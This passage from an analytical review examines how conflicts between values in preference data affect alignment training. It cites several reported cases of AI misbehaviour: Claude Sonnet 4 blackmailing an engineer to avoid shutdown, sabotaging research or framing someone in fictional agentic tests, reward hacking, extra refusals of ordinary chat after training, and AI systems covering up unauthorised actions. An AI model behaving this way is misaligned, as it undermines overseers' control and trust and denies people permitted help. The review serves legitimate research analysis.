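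To get more consistent pairs, the researchers added eight new answers to the original two for each prompt, then chose the consistent pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. Training on these pairs gave an average score of 77.78% across the two measures, compared with 64.41% for the original data. This gain of 13.37 points was the headline result of an earlier version of the paper, *Reward Consistency* (2025). It came entirely from harmlessness, which rose by 27.9 points while helpfulness fell by 1.2.

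The 2026 version highlights a larger gain of 23.07 points, from 63.60% to 86.67%, from training on both traits at once. But most of that gain didn't require the traits to agree. A comparison method that also generated new answers, but chose the pair with the largest gap in average score whether or not the traits agreed, reached 82.04%. The consistency rule therefore added only 4.63 points.

Xu and colleagues also tried adding some of the original, mildly inconsistent pairs back into their consistent data. This comes closer to isolating the effect of a minority of conflicts:

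| Inconsistent pairs added | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 73.0% |
| 20% | 75.0% | 74.3% |

Here the conflict pairs, whose labels favoured helpfulness, made the model more helpful but less harmless. Raising their share of the data to 10% lowered harmlessness by 2.3 points and raised helpfulness by 1.9. Going from 10% to 20% lowered harmlessness by another 7.1 points and raised helpfulness by 1.2. Some of the smaller differences could be noise, but the drop in harmlessness at 20% is large for such a small part of the data. Unlike the conflict pairs in Li and colleagues' experiment, these had a single label each, so no opposing label cancelled their effect.

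### Predicting the result from the conflict rate

If conflict pairs determine whether a model has to trade one trait for another, a developer might predict the trade-off before training. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two predictors, the conflict rate and the correlation between the two traits' scores in the starting model's answers. They trained models with MODPO at several weights and checked how often both traits improved.

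| Trait paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Weights at which both traits improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Verbosity, longer is better (HelpSteer) | 22.6% | One |
| Verbosity, shorter is better (HelpSteer) | 77.4% | None |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 16.4% | None |
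| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 18.1% | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 19.2% | None |

The prediction worked well in HelpSteer, which people labelled, where both traits improved less often when the conflict rate was higher. But it failed in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The second trait got worse at every weight, even though the conflict rates were lower than for complexity in HelpSteer and the correlations were above 0.8.

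A more basic problem with the UltraFeedback models was that their answers were long and repetitive. The answers ran to as many as 970 words, and in some cases more than 95% of them contained a repeated four-word phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with limits on repetition, the length fell by more than half and the scores for both traits rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The same change barely affected the HelpSteer scores. Much of the apparent conflict in UltraFeedback may therefore have come from long, repetitive answers. GPT-4's labels may have contributed, since GPT-4 seems to favour longer answers more than the human labellers do.

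But the two groups differed in starting model as well as labeller. Tsoi and Dönmez used Llama 2 7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback, and they trained each model only once. The failure could be partly due to the starting model. To find out, we'd need to train the same model on human and GPT-4 labels for the same pairs.

They also trained the reward model for the second trait on conflict pairs alone. For instruction-following in UltraFeedback, this brought the models close to a trade-off between the two traits but didn't produce one. The conflict-only set was also smaller and contained different pairs, so the change in results may not be due to the conflicts themselves.

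## Whether trained models hold one notion of goodness or several

Researchers can study what models learn from preference data instead of counting the conflicts in it. If most pairs are agreement pairs and a model learns a single "good answer" feature from them, training on one good trait should improve the others. Models that do well on one test of good behaviour should also do well on most others. Work from 2026 supports the first prediction in some settings and only weakly supports the second.

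Neither kind of result shows how often two traits conflict in the preference data, because pretraining can link traits that conflict in that data, and a model can keep traits separate even if they nearly always agree in it.

### Reward models trained on one trait or both

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's public data, using three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a newer open model. They trained each size separately on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, and both together, with three random seeds each time.

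Models trained on one trait often did far worse than chance on the other, as in the 2022 mixture experiment. For example, models trained only on harmlessness scored 18% on an easy helpfulness test. Pairs built from XSTest, the over-refusal test, give a better idea of what the models had learned. Each pair contains a refusal and an answer, and the refusal is correct only if the prompt is harmful.

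| Training data | Correct on harmful prompts | Correct on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

If a reward model ignored the prompt and preferred refusals at a fixed rate, its two scores would add up to 100%. The harmlessness-only scores add up to 104% and the helpfulness-only scores to 103%, so these models had learned to score refusals high or low, but had learned very little about when to refuse. The mixed models' scores add up to 150%, so these models had started to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, as Bai and colleagues suggested a reward model trained on both kinds of data might.

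Tanwar and Atanasova focus more on what the mixed models lost. They define retention as the share of pairs a mixed model gets right among those that at least one single-trait model gets right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, which they interpret as interference between the two objectives.

Retention is a harsh measure when the single-trait models have opposite preferences. If they disagree on every pair, one of them is always right, so retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. On a test where the wrong answer looks helpful but isn't, the harmlessness-only models scored 74%, the helpfulness-only models 23% and the mixed models 21%, and retention was 0.24. The researchers say that harmlessness training made the models more robust to misleading answers. But the harmlessness-only models may just tend to prefer whichever answer looks less helpful,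 which would explain both their high score on this test and their low score on the easy one. If so, the low retention doesn't show that the mixed models lost a skill.

### Neurons that both traits use

Tanwar and Atanasova also ranked the models' neurons, or individual units, by their average activity on each trait's data, then set the activity of the top 10% to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. They conclude that these neurons promote one trait and inhibit the other.

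Damage alone could produce the same pattern. A score of 5.8% is so far below chance that making the model's choices more random in any way will raise it. Zeroing the neurons raised the harmlessness-only models' accuracy to 32.8% on the harmless XSTest prompts and lowered it to 71.2% on the harmful ones. The two scores still add up to 104%, so the models had become less consistent in preferring refusals but no better at judging when a refusal was right.

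The two kinds of single-trait model relied on many of the same neurons. About half the neurons on either list were on both, compared with 30% when the researchers picked neurons at random from the same layers. Some of that excess may be unrelated to values, because both versions of a model start from the same pretrained network, and a neuron active on almost any text will make both lists.

These shared neurons mattered most in the mixed models. Zeroing them lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while zeroing the neurons specific to one trait lowered scores by about a point at most. The shared group is about twice as large as either trait-specific group, which isn't enough to explain the gap.

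The researchers tested whether the traits use these neurons in compatible ways by copying the neurons' activity from each single-trait model into the mixed one. They scored each test +1 if both copies moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. If every copy had some effect, −0.50 means that the two moved accuracy in opposite directions three times out of four. On helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, so the copies moved accuracy in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions. The evidence that the traits use the same neurons in conflicting ways therefore comes almost entirely from harmlessness tests, most of which are about whether to refuse a request.

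The models are also small. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the largest in Anthropic's 2022 study. A small network may reuse neurons because it has few to spare. We can check whether size matters by comparing each mixed model's accuracy on held-out Anthropic data with the average for its two single-trait counterparts:

| Network | Single-trait models | Mixed model | Points lost (rounded) |
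|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 4 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 6 |

In SmolLM2, the loss nearly disappears as the network grows, in line with what Bai and colleagues found. GPT-2 shows no such trend, though results for its largest mixed model varied a lot between seeds. Modern reward models may be hundreds of times larger, so assuming they have the same internal conflict would be risky.

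The study confirms that the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data rewards answering, while the harmlessness half rewards refusing. It can't show how often the two traits conflict within a pair of responses, because each pair has only one label. It also lacks a comparison with two traits that rarely conflict, such as helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer. If reward models trained on those traits interfered with each other just as much, the cause would be mixing two datasets, not a clash of values.

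### Whether models that pass one test pass the others

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues looked for a common factor across whole chat models. They ran 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, through 33 tests for deception, sycophancy, factual errors, unsafe medical advice and other failings. For each pair of tests, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

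The average correlation was 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. When the team shuffled the scores at random, the average nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The single weighted combination of tests that accounts for the most variation between models (the first principal component) explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15–21% for shuffled scores.

Some of the common factor is general ability, since a more capable model makes fewer factual mistakes. After the team adjusted for science, mathematics and programming scores, the average correlation fell to 0.063, still above the range expected by chance. When the team left out one test, a common factor calculated from the others also helped predict how models would rank on it, with an average correlation of 0.288 before the adjustment and 0.165 after it.

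The tests rank the models in very different orders, so one underlying level of goodness doesn't decide every result. But the tests are imperfect measures. EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks both measure reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and even their results weren't strongly correlated. The average correlation of 0.107 therefore probably understates how closely the traits themselves are related. The 13 models also come from one company and may be too similar for a common factor to stand out.

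These correlations are across models, so they aren't comparable with the ones calculated from conflict rates, which describe two answers to the same prompt. Suppose honesty and harmlessness agreed in every training pair, but OpenAI fixed a deception problem in one model and a medical-advice problem in the next. The two traits could then be uncorrelated across models even though their conflict rate was zero.

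### Training on competing values

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested whether training on good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong, and 12 subject areas, such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote many conversations for each combination of trait and subject, along with criteria for grading the replies.

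The instructions for the conversations asked for realistic situations with "competing values, conflicting interests, adversarial framing, or factual uncertainty", so that generic helpfulness or a blanket refusal wouldn't be enough. In one, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes, but changing them requires new firmware and most of the robots are busy. The criteria reward a reply that limits any update to a few robots that are charging and says what risk remains. The director gets less than requested because a cosmetic improvement isn't worth stopping the warehouse.

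The team replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three, in the statistical sense.

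In a stricter version, all the added conversations concerned health, and the resulting model beat its counterpart on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A third model, trained without health or science conversations, improved on health tests.

This is better evidence than the experiments that repaired misaligned models for the optimists' fourth premise, that models come to aim at goodness in general. Training on good behaviour in one area made the model behave better in other areas than ordinary training did, and nobody had made the model misaligned beforehand.

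But in the optimistic argument, broad goodness comes from data in which the traits agree, whereas this training data was full of cases in which they compete. The traits therefore don't seem to need to agree within each case, at least in the data a developer adds at this stage. Consistent verdicts across cases may be enough. In the warehouse conversation, the director's wishes conflict with safety, but the model receives a single reward that settles the conflict, and the rewards in similar conversations settle it similarly. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each conflict pair had two opposing labels, which largely cancelled out.

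A model may even learn more from hard cases than from easy ones. Reinforcement learning changes a model only if some of its answers score higher than others, and a modern model's answers to an easy request may all score about the same. On the traits the team tested directly, ordinary training left plenty of room for improvement, with an average score of only 0.406 out of 1. The added conversations raised it to 0.607.

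The experiment doesn't show that hard cases work better than easy ones, because the team didn't train a model on easy cases for the same traits. Some of the conversations may have been difficult because of missing facts or a manipulative user rather than a conflict between values. The model had also already been through pretraining, and the other 95% of its reinforcement learning may have contained many cases in which good traits agreed. Either could have linked the traits before the new data strengthened them.

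### Helpfulness as a substitute for goodness

One of the team's control experiments is evidence against a single notion of goodness. The team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the 15 traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests of alignment and health, whereas the model trained with the original rewards had improved on seven.

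If helpfulness and goodness were the same thing to the model, rewarding one should have improved the other. On these conversations, it evidently did not. Another possible explanation is that ordinary training already rewards helpfulness so heavily that another 5% makes no difference.

The new model also refused more often than the ordinarily trained one. Its refusal rate was 23.9% compared with 13.2% on a set of 20 tests, and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday chat. Some of the extra refusals may be appropriate, since many of the tests involve unsafe requests. The increase in everyday chat is harder to justify and suggests that the training shifted the trade-off towards caution as well as improving the model's judgement.

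To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that both models had answered. The new model still did better on 19 of the 20 tests, by an average of 0.110. But seven of the 20 tests measure the traits it was trained on, and the average gain on the other 13 works out at 0.061. The gain was 0.002 on a test of scheming, and the new model did very slightly worse on a test of deception in its written reasoning. So refusals don't explain the whole improvement, but they may explain much of it on some tests of deception.

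Another experiment suggests that training can loosen the link between traits. The team fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which usually makes a model misbehave more widely. They compared the new model with an earlier version that had not yet been through reinforcement learning:

| Model before the harmful training | Average fall on two health tests | Average fall on three general alignment tests |
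|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Trained on beneficial traits | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Both models got much worse at health questions, but the one trained on 15 beneficial traits kept most of its good behaviour elsewhere. If one feature controlled behaviour in both areas, we'd expect both scores to fall together. However, the health tests also measure factual accuracy, so a model could lose points on them without becoming less well-meaning. We also can't tell from this comparison whether the traits themselves preserved the good behaviour, because any large amount of reinforcement learning might have the same effect.

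### Advice about ethical dilemmas

Anthropic also got good results from training on difficult cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it acts as an agent, taking actions such as sending emails. In some, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time.

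The team thinks this happened because, in unfamiliar agentic scenarios, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Nearly all the data used to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary chats without tools. The model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So some of what it had learned about goodness from chat data depended on the setting and on the character it was playing.

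Training on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in all of which the assistant behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. For a second set of examples, the model that wrote them was prompted to think carefully about its values, and the prompt was removed before training. The assistant's actions were equally good in both sets, but it explained its ethical reasoning more in the second. Training on the second set reduced misbehaviour to 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

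The team reached the same level with 3 million tokens (word fragments) of a very different kind of data as with 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. In the new data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, so these conversations, like OpenAI's, involve conflicts between good things. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act on more of the network without human approval. Attacks are outpacing the staff, but an earlier automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests letting the system make easily reversible changes immediately while people approve the riskier ones.

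The quality of the reasoning also mattered a lot. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

A preference comparison records which answer won but not why. Two datasets with the same prompts, choices and conflict rate could therefore differ greatly in how well the good behaviour they teach generalises to new situations, depending on the reasons given in the winning answers. Anthropic's results suggest that these reasons can matter more than whether the training examples resemble the test.

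Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the preference model from RLHF to select training examples from the test-like scenarios. This worked even worse than the selection method that had reduced misbehaviour to 15%. They believe the preference model was a poor judge of good behaviour in this setting. It had learned to score answers from comparisons, and that learning evidently didn't extend to agents facing a dilemma. This counts against the view that comparisons teach a single, general notion of goodness, but it doesn't show whether the comparisons contained many conflicts. A dataset of only agreement pairs could leave the same gap if all of them came from chats.

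The team also trained the model on synthetic documents about AI. Some explicitly stated that an AI which follows the constitution in one respect also follows it in others, to link the different behaviours. But the most effective documents resembled ordinary internet text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way. Even after training on such documents, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model can represent a good character without fully identifying with it.

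### How far alignment training spreads

The advice data also improved results on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour, so its effect went beyond the three kinds of scenario. But Claude and other AI systems have continued to misbehave. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that they have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, argues that the company increasingly needs research into what happens inside models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

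Kutasov and colleagues also found that alignment training can have narrow effects. Training on scenarios similar to the test barely reduced misbehaviour at first. Enough of this training did reduce it, but the improvement didn't carry over to their broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The advice data was the best of many datasets the team tried, so its success shows that good behaviour can spread widely, not that it usually does. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer models work as agents in many more kinds of situation.

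How broadly good traits generalize doesn't establish whether they conflicted in the training data. To test how conflict affects generalization, a developer could train copies of one model on equally varied data with consistent verdicts, changing only the share of cases in which values compete. Li and colleagues varied that share in their DPO experiments, but they measured only the traits they had trained, and their conflict pairs had opposing labels. OpenAI and Anthropic tested behaviour far from the training data but didn't vary the share of conflicts.
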